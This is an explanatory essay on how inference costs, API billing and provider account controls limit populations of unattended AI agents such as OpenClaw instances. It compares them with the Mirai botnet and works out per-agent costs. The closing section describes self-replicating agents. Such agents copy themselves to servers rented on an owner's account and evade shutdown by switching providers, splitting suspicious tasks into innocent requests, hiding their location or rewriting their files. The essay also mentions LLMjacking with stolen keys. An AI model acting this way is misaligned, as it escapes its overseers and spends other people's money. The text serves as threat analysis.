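# Inference cost, API billing and stolen cloud credentials as limits on AI agent populations

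## What an AI agent needs from the machine it runs on

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, such as reading mail, running commands on a computer and sending replies. Each step requires inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Inference takes specialised hardware that somebody has to buy, rent or pay for by use. Ordinary malicious software does not need this hardware, so the operator of a botnet, a network of infected devices, can command hundreds of thousands of cheap cameras and routers and pay for little more than some control servers.

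The difference matters most for agents that run unattended, such as one whose owner has forgotten it or one that an attacker has installed on someone else's machine. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the software alone doesn't limit how many of these agents can run. The need for inference might limit their number. If it does, who controls that limit?

### What a botnet node does

Mirai, which spread in the second half of 2016, shows how little a botnet needs from each device. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed how it worked from the released source code and seven months of network measurements. An infected device sent connection requests to pseudorandom internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins. When one answered, the bot tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If a pair worked,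 the bot sent it to a report server. A separate loader program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed a matching copy of the malware. The new bot then scanned for further victims and waited for a command to flood a target with traffic.

A very weak computer can do all of this. Most of the Mirai-infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The majority scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second, which the researchers call a strict underestimate because bots also paused scanning to do other work. Mirai still infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016. Its early attack on the website Krebs on Security exceeded 600 gigabits a second.

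Memory is the figure to compare with what an agent needs. OpenWrt is a project that makes replacement software for routers. Its notice *Warning about 4/32 devices* recommends 128 MB of working memory for the 21.02 release and describes 32 MB as barely enough for minimal router functions. Cameras are in the same range. HiSilicon's data sheet *Hi3516CV610 超高清智慧视觉SoC* (2024) covers a family of camera chips, the smallest of which has 64 MB (512 megabits) of built-in memory.

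The owners of the cameras and routers paid for the electricity and bandwidth, while the operators paid for the few servers that controlled them. Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, the network company Akamai saw attack commands from 484 control servers, counted by address, across all the competing versions of Mirai. Because an attack command is a short message, each additional bot added almost nothing to an operator's bill.

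### The files, the framework and the model

An agent has three parts with very different hardware needs. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, clearly separates them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used it to run six agents around the clock and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had 20 GB of storage on its own rented virtual machine, a share of a larger server that behaves like a separate computer.

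The first part is a folder of text files. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md a persona, and MEMORY.md the notes the agent keeps between sessions. The folder also contains daily logs. The files that define an agent total roughly 50 KB, less than many photographs, and the agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. They survive a restart of the machine, whereas a Mirai infection disappeared when the device restarted. One OpenClaw command packs the files into a portable backup.

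The second part is the agent framework, the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agent designs, describes OpenClaw as a single long-running process that handles messages, runs tools and connects to a model. A message, a scheduled job or a timer starts a turn. The framework combines the instruction files, the descriptions of available skills and the conversation so far into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The framework runs the command on the host, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is done or the model's reply contains no tool request.

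The model keeps nothing between calls, so the framework has to send the background again each time. According to an appendix of *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw inserts the contents of the workspace files on every turn. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by Bau Lab, the university group behind the experiment, instead describes the agent opening some of the files itself at the start of a session, but the text reaches the model either way.

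By default the timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, starts a turn every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, whether or not anyone has written to the agent. But Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal on their own, and readily asked their owners for instructions instead. The lab's web page describes the agents setting up their own email without being told how, while the paper reports that getting email accounts took significant human help. The paper is the better guide to how much attention these agents needed in February 2026, but it tested only Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, and stronger models have appeared since.

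An agent's files and framework fit on almost any small server. OpenClaw's *Raspberry Pi* guide, for a hobbyist computer about the size of a bank card, gives the minimum as 1 GB of memory, one processor core and 500 MB of disk space, and puts typical hardware at $35 to $80. *PicoClaw* (2026), a leaner framework from Sipeed, a maker of small computer boards, is supposed to run in under 10 MB of memory on a $10 board, although Sipeed says recent versions may use 10 to 20 MB. These are the maker's own figures, and they exclude the memory used by the agent's tools. Even so, 20 MB is less than a third of the memory on HiSilicon's smallest camera chip, and PicoClaw runs on the MIPS, ARM and x86 processor families that most of the Mirai samples targeted. Some of the devices that once made up a botnet could therefore, on paper, hold an agent's files and framework.

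They could not hold the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training has set, and the computer must keep them in fast memory while the model runs. In practice that usually means GPU memory, the memory attached to a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most inference. The basic calculation, which Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, sets out, is

memory for the parameters = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

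Meta designed Muse Glimmer, for example, to run agents on consumer hardware (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026). Its roughly 29.6 billion parameters fill about 59 GB at two bytes each, a common precision. Meta also supplies a version that stores each parameter in roughly 4 bits, or half a byte, which reduces the total to about 15 GB. That is still more than 200 times the memory of the 64 MB camera chip and about fifteen times the minimum for OpenClaw itself.

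Besides its parameters, a model stores intermediate results for the text it is processing, and this cache grows with the length of the text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers meter and bill use by the token. Agents work with long texts, and NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* guide sets a minimum of 32,000 tokens for OpenClaw. Meta accordingly designed Muse Glimmer for machines with 32 GB of GPU memory, which it calls "the practical ceiling for consumer-grade hardware".

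OpenClaw's *Local models* guide recommends more hardware: at least two fully equipped Mac Studio computers or a GPU machine costing about $30,000 for comfortable use. It says a single 24 GB GPU is suitable only for lighter prompts and gives slower answers. That advice predates Muse Glimmer, and the minimum cost has probably fallen since. It is harder to tell how much capability an agent loses by using such a small model, because Meta's scorecard compares Muse Glimmer only with two other open models of similar size. OpenClaw warns against running any model on a Raspberry Pi because even small ones are too slow to be useful.

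Like a botnet node, an agent host (the machine that holds an agent's files and framework) can be small and cheap because the demanding work happens elsewhere. But a Mirai control server could send one short order to thousands of devices, whereas a model has to process a long text for every agent at every step. If the model stops responding, the framework can keep starting a turn every half hour, but the agent will do nothing.

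### Three places where the model can run

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) notes that an operator can substitute one model for another, hosted or local, without changing the software that runs the agent. The substitution does change who pays and who can cut the agent off.

| Where the model runs | Who pays in legitimate use | What gives access | Who can switch it off |
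|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's service | The account holder, usually per token | An API key or cloud credential | The provider or the account holder |
| A rented GPU | The renter, usually by the hour | An account with the rental company | The rental company or the renter |
| A GPU on the agent host | The machine's owner, through hardware and electricity | Control of the machine | Whoever controls the machine or its power supply |

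Most agents on small hosts depend on a provider, the organisation that supplies the model as a service. The agent's framework sends requests to the model through an API, the provider's interface for software, and the provider charges for them. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. For example, Raspberry Pi's website describes a wedding photo booth that runs OpenClaw on the small computer and uses an OpenAI key to access the model. Large cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to models. An agent using their models may instead have a cloud credential, which is an access key or service-account key for a general cloud account and may also give access to storage and servers.

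Neither kind of credential proves who is using it. Anyone who copies a working key can send requests at the account holder's expense, which is called LLMjacking when done without permission. The provider can cut off an agent's model calls by refusing its key or closing the account, without knowing where the agent's host is or having access to it. Revoking a key shared by a hundred agents stops the model calls of all of them. The host's owner has less control in one respect, because deleting the agent there doesn't stop a backup running on another machine.

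However, a provider can cut an agent off only from its own service. OpenClaw's configuration accepts a list of fallback models, and the example in its Raspberry Pi guide lists an Anthropic model first and an OpenAI model second. An agent with credentials for both can keep running if either company cuts it off. Stopping it requires action by both companies or by someone with access to the host.

When an agent's model runs on a rented GPU, the model's developer sends no bill and has no account to close. The model must be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, as with Muse Glimmer. Models such as Claude are available only as a service, so they can't be run this way. The renter installs the model on a machine in a data centre and configures the framework to use it. The rental company still has a customer and a payment method on file, and it can shut the machine down. The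 renter normally pays for as long as they keep the machine, so an idle agent costs as much as a busy one unless several agents share the GPU. Larger models cost more to run. According to CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, a model that exceeds the memory of one GPU needs several, with high-speed links between them.

An agent that uses an open-weight model may still depend on a provider. Four of the six agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, but the appendix shows that every agent in the study connected to its model through an API. Many owners of small machines will do the same because their machines don't have enough memory to run the model.

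If the agent's host has its own GPU, no outside company has to approve each call to the model. In Sipeed's list of supported services, nearly every hosted model needs an API key, Amazon's service needs AWS credentials, and Ollama and vLLM, two programs that run models on the user's own hardware, need no credentials. The machine's owner pays for the GPU in advance and afterwards mainly for electricity. OpenClaw warns that local models also skip the filters that providers apply to requests and answers. An internet provider can still disconnect the host, which would cut the agent off from its mail and the web, but the model would keep running.

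An intruder who takes over a machine that can run the agent's model also gets its computing power, while the owner pays for the electricity. This case is the closest to an ordinary botnet, and it would include a worm that runs its own model on captured GPUs. Such a worm would have far fewer possible hosts than Mirai, because each host needs many gigabytes of suitable memory.

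## What it costs to keep an agent running

An agent that uses a provider's model adds to a bill with every call. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the framework sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. The cost over a day is

daily cost = calls a day × (input tokens per call × input price + output tokens per call × output price).

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for long-running coding and office work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. An agent usually sends far more text than it gets back, so input can make up most of its bill even though output costs five times as much per token.

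### Why agents send so much text

Because the framework resends the background and the earlier steps with every call, the input grows as a task goes on. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of replies and tool results. The first call sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the fortieth 88,000. If B is the fixed background and a is the text that each step adds, then

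total input after n calls = n × B + a × n(n − 1)/2.

For 40 calls this comes to 1.96 million tokens, an average of 49,000 a call, even though the conversation never exceeds about 90,000 tokens. Doubling the task to 80 calls multiplies the input by 3.6. A framework can slow this growth by summarising or dropping older text, but this may remove something the agent needs later.

Anthropic estimates that the definitions a model needs to operate a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to every request. An average web page adds about 2,500, and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. If an agent reads such a paper with Opus 5.5 and keeps it in the conversation, every later call costs another 50 cents, unless a discount for repeated text applies.

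### A light agent and a continuous agent

A light agent that calls Opus 5.5 once at each of OpenClaw's default heartbeats makes 48 calls a day. If each call has 50,000 input tokens ($0.20) and 1,000 output tokens ($0.02), it costs $0.22, and the agent costs $10.56 a day to run. Within eight days, the calls cost more than an $80 Raspberry Pi.

A continuous agent makes calls of the same size every 30 seconds. It makes 2,880 calls a day, which cost $633.60, or about $231,000 a year.

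The two agents differ only in the number of calls they make, and a light agent can easily become more like a continuous one. The technology publisher O'Reilly notes that a single agent task can involve dozens of model calls as the agent searches, uses tools and checks its work. If every heartbeat led to 20 calls, the light agent would cost $211.20 a day, and at 60 calls it would cost as much as the continuous agent. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested rarely pursued goals on their own, so the light agent is probably the better model of an agent that nobody is using.

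Running 100,000 light agents would cost about $1.06 million a day at these prices. By comparison, the operators of the Mirai botnet controlled up to 600,000 devices and paid for a few control servers.

### Discounts for repeated text

Much of the text an agent sends in each call repeats the previous call. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed form of that text and charges less when a later call reuses it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read stored text, a twentieth of the normal input price. Storing the text costs more than sending it normally, at $5 per million tokens for five minutes or $8 for an hour.

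If 45,000 of the 50,000 input tokens are the same in every call, reading them from the cache costs $0.009, the 5,000 new tokens cost $0.02, and the output costs $0.02. A call then costs $0.049 instead of $0.22, and the continuous agent's daily bill falls from $633.60 to about $141.

A light agent makes a call every half hour, so text stored for five minutes would always expire before the next call. Paying to store it each time would raise the daily bill to $12.72. One-hour storage lowers the bill to about $2.35 a day, plus 36 cents each time the text has to be stored again. This assumes that each use renews the hour. Otherwise the agent would have to store the text again at every second call, and caching would save nothing.

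*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives measurements from agents working on five coding tasks, priced at the list rates for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At the lowest reasoning setting, 89.9% of the tokens were cached input, 6.6% were new input and 3.6% were output. At the highest setting, cached input rose to 94.4% and output fell to 2.5%. The two examples above are close to these proportions, but their 2% output is slightly low.

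The costs divide very differently, with output making up 53.6% of spending at the lowest setting and 50% at the highest, because caching had made most of the input so cheap. Estimating from the published shares, the same runs would have cost roughly 3.4 to 4.4 times as much without the caching discount. Input therefore dominates an agent's bill only when the agent pays full price for repeated text. These were coding runs with a set task, so they don't show how many calls an unattended agent makes in a day.

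Anthropic's own example of an agent's bill is a one-hour coding session on its hosted agent service, in which Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost $0.50, and Anthropic charges another $0.08 for running the session. Caching lowers the total only from $0.58 to about $0.43. This session has about three input tokens for every output token, while the measured coding runs had between 27 and 39. An agent that resends a long conversation dozens of times in an hour would cost considerably more than this example.

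The example is more useful for the price of hosting. At $0.08 an hour, hosting an agent session that never stopped would cost $1.92 a day, excluding model usage. Model usage for the continuous agent costs more than 70 times as much, even with caching.

Anthropic also halves its token prices for requests that can wait to be processed in a batch. A light agent that makes one call per heartbeat might be able to run this way, at $5.28 a day without caching. An agent in the middle of a task needs each answer before it can make the next call, so batching is of little use to it.

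### Cheaper models

Switching to a cheaper model saves more than any of these discounts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, one fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5. Prompts longer than 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token. Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the price list, costs twice as much as Opus 5.5.

| Model | Cost per call | Light agent, per day | Continuous agent, per day | 100,000 light agents, per day |
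|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $0.44 | $21.12 | $1,267.20 | $2.11 million |
| Opus 5.5 | $0.22 | $10.56 | $633.60 | $1.06 million |
| Opus 5.5 with caching | $0.049 | $2.35 | $141.12 | $235,000 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.0055 | $0.26 | $15.84 | $26,400 |
| Haiku 5.5 with caching | $0.00145 | $0.07 | $4.18 | $6,960 |

The rows with caching are based on 45,000 repeated tokens per call and exclude the small cost of first storing them. All the figures exclude tools the provider bills separately, such as web searches at one cent each.

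With caching, a light agent on Haiku 5.5 costs about $25 a year. Even a population as large as Mirai at its peak would cost about $42,000 a day, which is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a large criminal business. But the agents would be less capable. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple, high-volume work such as classifying messages and extracting information, and Opus for the most complex reasoning. A weaker model may also need more attempts to finish a task, which would offset some of the saving.

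### Sharing a rented GPU

A renter pays for a GPU by the hour, so the cost per agent depends on how many agents share it:

daily cost per agent = 24 × hourly rent ÷ number of agents.

At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the GPU costs $48 a day. One continuous agent with the GPU to itself would cost that much, compared with $633.60 on Opus 5.5 and $15.84 on Haiku 5.5. If light agents shared the GPU, five would be enough to make it cheaper per agent than Opus at full price. It would take 182 to match Haiku, or about 690 if the Haiku agents used caching.

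Those numbers are only possible if the GPU can keep up. With 182 light agents, a call arrives every ten seconds on average, and the GPU has to process about 5,000 input tokens and write about 100 output tokens every second. Whether it can do this depends partly on the model's size and on how much repeated text the GPU can keep in memory instead of processing it again. If every agent's timer goes off on the hour, the calls have to queue, although a light agent can usually wait.

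At 182 agents per GPU, a population of 100,000 would need about 550 GPUs, which would cost $26,400 a day to rent, the same as using Haiku 5.5 without caching. If rent doubled to $4 an hour, each GPU would have to serve twice as many agents to match the hosted price. Renting is therefore unlikely to save money on simple agents unless the renter keeps the GPUs busy, and its main attraction would be independence from a model provider.

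Better hardware should gradually lower these costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Raw performance also understates the improvement for agents. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

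Rents may not fall as fast, because demand is growing too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A shortage would let GPU owners keep more of the gain.

### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to several hundredfold. They measure different things, so the projected cost of an agent population in a year or two depends heavily on which estimate is used.

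In an early estimate, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores examined, prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest falls were so recent that Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

The price per token doesn't capture the whole fall in cost, because a newer model may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) therefore measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that the measure uses the cheapest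 way to reach the score at each date.

In their best-known example, the price fell much faster than this average. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, in January 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026 at $0.0004, a roughly 725-fold fall in under 18 months. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over that time.

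Extending the trend too far is also risky. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that the fall began at 66% a quarter and slowed to 32% after two years. At the slower rate, costs would fall a little under fivefold a year.

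Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of achieving a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, on tests including knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They attribute about a 3-fold annual improvement to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. But the price of running the most advanced models on the benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

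Estimates based on price lists show the slowest price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. It tracked each model's own price from month to month and found that prices fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. When it used benchmark scores to compare models of equal capability, it found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%.

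The gap arises because companies seldom reduce the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar or lower price. On Anthropic's price list, for example, the older Opus 4.1 still costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A light agent that stayed on Opus 4.1 would cost $39.60 a day to run, nearly four times as much as on Opus 5.5. An index that followed only Opus 4.1 would show no price change.

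In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which are annual declines of about 47% and 36%. This is close to Zhu's capability-adjusted figure, though Du used a different method.

The table converts the estimates to a common scale, the factor by which the price falls in a year.

| Estimate | What stays the same | What the price is for | Annual fall |
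|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, individual models | The model | A token | 1.07-fold |
| Du | The price tier | A token | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | Capability across many benchmarks | A token | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The score on a benchmark | Running the benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | The score on a benchmark | Reaching the score in the cheapest way | 13-fold |
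| Epoch AI, early estimate | The score on a benchmark | A token | 9- to 900-fold |

Roodman's figure is higher than Zhu's, but little of the gap arises because Roodman follows the cheapest models while Zhu covers the whole market. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The number of tokens a model uses probably explains more of the gap, along with the choice of tests and dates. Zhu's price records go back to February 2024, but his main estimates start in January 2025, after some of the large early falls. His capability-adjusted index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

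The estimates in the November 2026 revision of Zhu's paper are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price of a completed task. An earlier version reported a fall, but Zhu withdrew that result in the revision. His token counts came from one set of measurements in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months, and his data included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. The revised estimates can neither confirm nor contradict Roodman's 13-fold figure.

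None of these measures tracks an agent's bill closely. A multiple-choice physics question takes one call, with no tools and no long history to resend. Zhu's main index assumes three input tokens per output token and leaves out caching discounts, which change an agent's bill more than a year's fall in the index does. The most useful measure would be the cost of the same long agent task, at the same success rate, on several dates.

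Running 100,000 light agents at today's capability costs $1.06 million a day. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about $81,000 a day, but with Zhu's 40% fall it would still be about $634,000.

### When cost limits the number of agents

A single light agent costs between 7 cents and about $10 a day on the models most likely to run it, so cost is a weak limit. Its owner could forget it and not notice the charge for months, especially if the same account pays for other work. Someone with an ordinary income could keep a few dozen agents running by choosing a cheap model.

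The bill grows with every agent, so a fixed budget limits how many an operator can run. On Opus 5.5, $1,000 a day pays for 94 light agents that occasionally check for messages, or about 425 with caching. On Haiku 5.5 with caching, it pays for more than 14,000. The same budget pays for one continuous Opus 5.5 agent that works all day on hard problems, or seven with caching. An operator would need far more money to run both many light agents and a few continuous ones.

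Falling prices will loosen this limit more for simple work than for demanding work. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord about the cost of using AI, Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often inherently require more steps. Each step is another call, and without caching the total cost grows faster than the number of steps because each call processes a longer conversation. Operators may also spend any savings on a better model or a longer task.

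The operator's budget is a tighter limit than the world's supply of computing. In October 2026, Epoch AI argued that the AI computing capacity companies are building could support more agents than the United States has workers. A population of 100,000 agents would be tiny by comparison, but its operator would still have to pay for its calls or make someone else pay.

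## How accounts and billing give model providers control

An operator needs an account with a model provider to pay for an agent's calls, and the provider can refuse, limit or close that account. Anthropic and OpenAI say they limit accounts to prevent abuse and share out computing capacity. These limits also determine how many unattended agents one account can support.

### From sign-up to suspension

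A new OpenAI customer adds payment details and buys at least $5 of credit, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. OpenAI then has an email address and a payment method, but it may not know who the customer is. It may ask for proof of identity before a customer can use certain products or models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. An individual has to show a physical government ID and sometimes take a selfie, and a business may have to supply its registration number and official documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases".

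OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account and may block anyone who tries to verify several, which makes it harder for one person to hold many verified accounts. But a customer who fails verification keeps their existing access, so an agent using a model that doesn't require verification can keep using it. Verification identifies the account holder, who may not be the person using the account's key.

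New accounts start with little capacity. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a new customer may begin in an Evaluation tier with reduced limits, which the company uses partly to prevent fraud. Each standard tier above it has a monthly spending cap. The table shows how many light agents each tier could support for a 30-day month.

| Tier | Monthly cap | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 with caching | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 with caching |
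|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 1 | 7 | 63 | 239 |
| Build | $1,000 | 3 | 14 | 126 | 478 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 631 | 2,834 | 6,000 | 60,000 |

The spending cap determines every figure except the two for Haiku on the Scale tier. For those two, the account would first reach its rate limits, which restrict requests and tokens per minute. On the Start tier, the rate limits for Opus 5.5 would allow 1,200 light agents if their calls were evenly spread, but they would spend the $500 in under an hour. Anthropic applies both kinds of limit to the customer's whole organisation, so creating more keys doesn't raise them.

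An operator with 100,000 light agents on Opus 5.5 at full price would need 159 Scale accounts, or 100,000 Start accounts. With Haiku 5.5 and caching, two Scale accounts would be enough, and Anthropic could stop the whole population by suspending both. Spreading the agents over 419 Start accounts would make them harder to stop, but the operator would have to open and fund each one.

Anthropic raises usage limits automatically, based on an account's history and standing, and no deposit will speed this up, according to its *How can I advance my Claude API usage to Tier 2*. OpenAI instead bases limits on how much a customer has paid. According to its *Rate limits*, a customer who has paid $5 can use up to $100 a month, and one who has paid $1,000 can use up to $200,000. Prepaid customers must still buy credit before using it, whatever their limit.

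Both companies also restrict sudden growth. Anthropic lets an account's use of a model rise each minute by a set amount above its recent peak. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, use could grow more than tenfold in an hour and a half, so the restriction would slow only a population that spreads very fast.

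The provider receives the full text of each call an agent makes and can see when it arrived and which account to charge. An account that sends similar requests all night is probably run by a program, but so are many legitimate accounts. The provider can't see what else is on the agent's host or whether backups exist elsewhere.

A provider that finds abuse can restrict or close the account. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced rules that took effect on 12 November. They prohibit using stolen data or false payment details to get paid features, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). Anthropic can respond with a warning, slower access, suspension or termination. UNN's *You can lose access for insulting Claude* (2026) adds that customers may not use another account to get round a block. To enforce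 that rule, Anthropic has to recognise a returning customer, perhaps from a reused card or ID, or from an agent that sends the same instruction files.

### When nobody is watching the account

An agent that uses a provider's model needs someone to keep paying for it, so ordinary billing can stop it even if everyone has forgotten it exists. A forgotten router, by contrast, keeps working as long as it has electricity and a connection.

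OpenAI puts new API customers on prepaid credit. An agent costing $10.56 a day, like the light agent on Opus 5.5, would use up the default $10 purchase in less than a day, while one costing 7 cents a day would take nearly five months. Credit expires after a year, so even a large balance can't fund a cheap agent indefinitely. Access may continue briefly after the credit runs out, because OpenAI takes time to process usage and lets the balance go below zero. Someone then has to add credit to restore access, because repeating the request won't restore it, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

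OpenAI turns on automatic top-ups by default when a customer sets up billing. Unless the customer sets a monthly limit, OpenAI charges the card whenever the balance falls below a threshold. These charges can continue until the card expires, the bank refuses a payment or someone questions them. OpenAI emails the account holder when a top-up fails, but an agent using the account keeps running until the remaining credit is gone.

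A monthly cap stops an agent only temporarily. When an account reaches its cap, Anthropic rejects further calls until the first day of the next month, unless it grants a higher limit sooner. OpenClaw's timer can keep starting turns in the meantime, so a forgotten agent would resume on its own. On the Start tier, an agent using Opus 5.5 continuously would reach the cap after about 19 hours each month, or three and a half days with caching. A single light agent would cost about $317 a month and never reach it. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, the spending limits that customers set for themselves also reset monthly.

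A forgotten agent is more likely to go unnoticed on a company account. The $317 is less than 0.2% of the Scale tier's monthly cap, and Anthropic's largest customers have no monthly cap. A company can set a lower limit for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, but somebody has to think of doing so. Anthropic warns that a limit on the default workspace may miss some use, including sessions on its hosted agent service, although the organisation's overall limit covers them.

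Free access doesn't require a card, but it usually runs out sooner. OpenAI's free tier limits usage to $100 a month, and this limit doesn't come with $100 in credit. Someone could open more free accounts when the first one runs out. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, an angry customer claims that large-scale abusers already create thousands of free accounts. The customer was arguing against bans on paying users.

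A customer complained that Google had blocked people who connected OpenClaw to subscriptions for Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Flat-rate subscriptions suit agents because extra calls cost the subscriber nothing up to the plan's usage limits, but they suit providers less well because an agent can use far more computing than a person typing questions.

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans with outside agent frameworks, starting with OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that the change left thousands of users facing costs up to 50 times higher to run their agents.

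In May Anthropic announced a compromise. Subscribers could use agent frameworks again, but from 15 June the frameworks' calls would be charged at full API prices to a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* explained that the agent would stop when the credit ran out unless the subscriber had turned on paid extra use. A light agent running on Opus 5.5 without caching would use up $20 in less than two days.

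Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. In mid-November, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* still told subscribers that outside apps drew on their ordinary plan limits. A neglected agent can therefore keep running within those limits as long as somebody pays for the subscription.

Since 7 October, some Claude plans have also included monthly API credits, worth up to $500 on a Team plan. That is enough to run a light agent on Opus 5.5 all month. If the credit renews automatically after it is first claimed, a forgotten agent could keep running without the company ever receiving a separate bill for it.

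### Shutting down an agent that copies itself

Billing is an effective way to stop a neglected agent because nobody is trying to restore its access. An agent that tries to keep itself running is harder to stop. *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), an essay by eggsyntax, examines agents that copy themselves to new servers and run there without human control.

In the essay's harmless example, Alice asks her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account with the hosting company DigitalOcean to rent a virtual server. It installs OpenClaw, copies over SOUL.md and its other personality files, and starts the new agent. This becomes dangerous if Alice stops paying attention, or if a copy runs somewhere she can't control.

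BobClaw can replicate without copying a model. Its own files total about 50 KB, and the framework is free to download. eggsyntax calculates that even if an agent's notes brought the total to 1 MB, the files would be a millionth of the size of a 500-billion-parameter model and would take about a second to upload. Stealing a leading company's model is much harder, so eggsyntax expects agents that copy only their files to appear first. These agents still depend on other people's services, because each copy needs a host, a model and a way to pay for them.

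eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, with agents running scams, sending spam and wasting computing power. The agents could also evolve. Each copy can edit its own files, and the versions that are best at surviving and spreading will become more common.

Someone has to notice such an agent before they can shut it down. An agent that isn't doing obvious harm looks like any other web application that calls a model. The essay then considers four ways to stop the agent.

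The hosting company can switch off the server if the agent is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host. This is harder if the agent hides its location or runs on a network of many machines with no central operator. A project called Moltbunker advertises such a network for agents. eggsyntax thinks it is probably a cryptocurrency scam but considers a real version plausible within a year. A commenter who looked into Moltbunker found no working demonstration.

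The model provider can block the agent's calls or instruct its model not to take part. eggsyntax expects this to work only partly, because the agent can switch to another provider or break a suspicious task into requests that look innocent. Providers also handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and an agent can hide in that traffic. In a reply to a commenter, eggsyntax agrees that a provider could easily find the copies if it knew a piece of text that all of them used and nobody else did, but thinks such text is hard to identify.

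This may be easier with OpenClaw than the reply suggests, because unedited copies keep sending the same distinctive instructions. If investigators recovered the files from one host, a provider could search its traffic for those instructions to find the other copies. The agents could escape by rewriting their files, but they would have to do it before the search.

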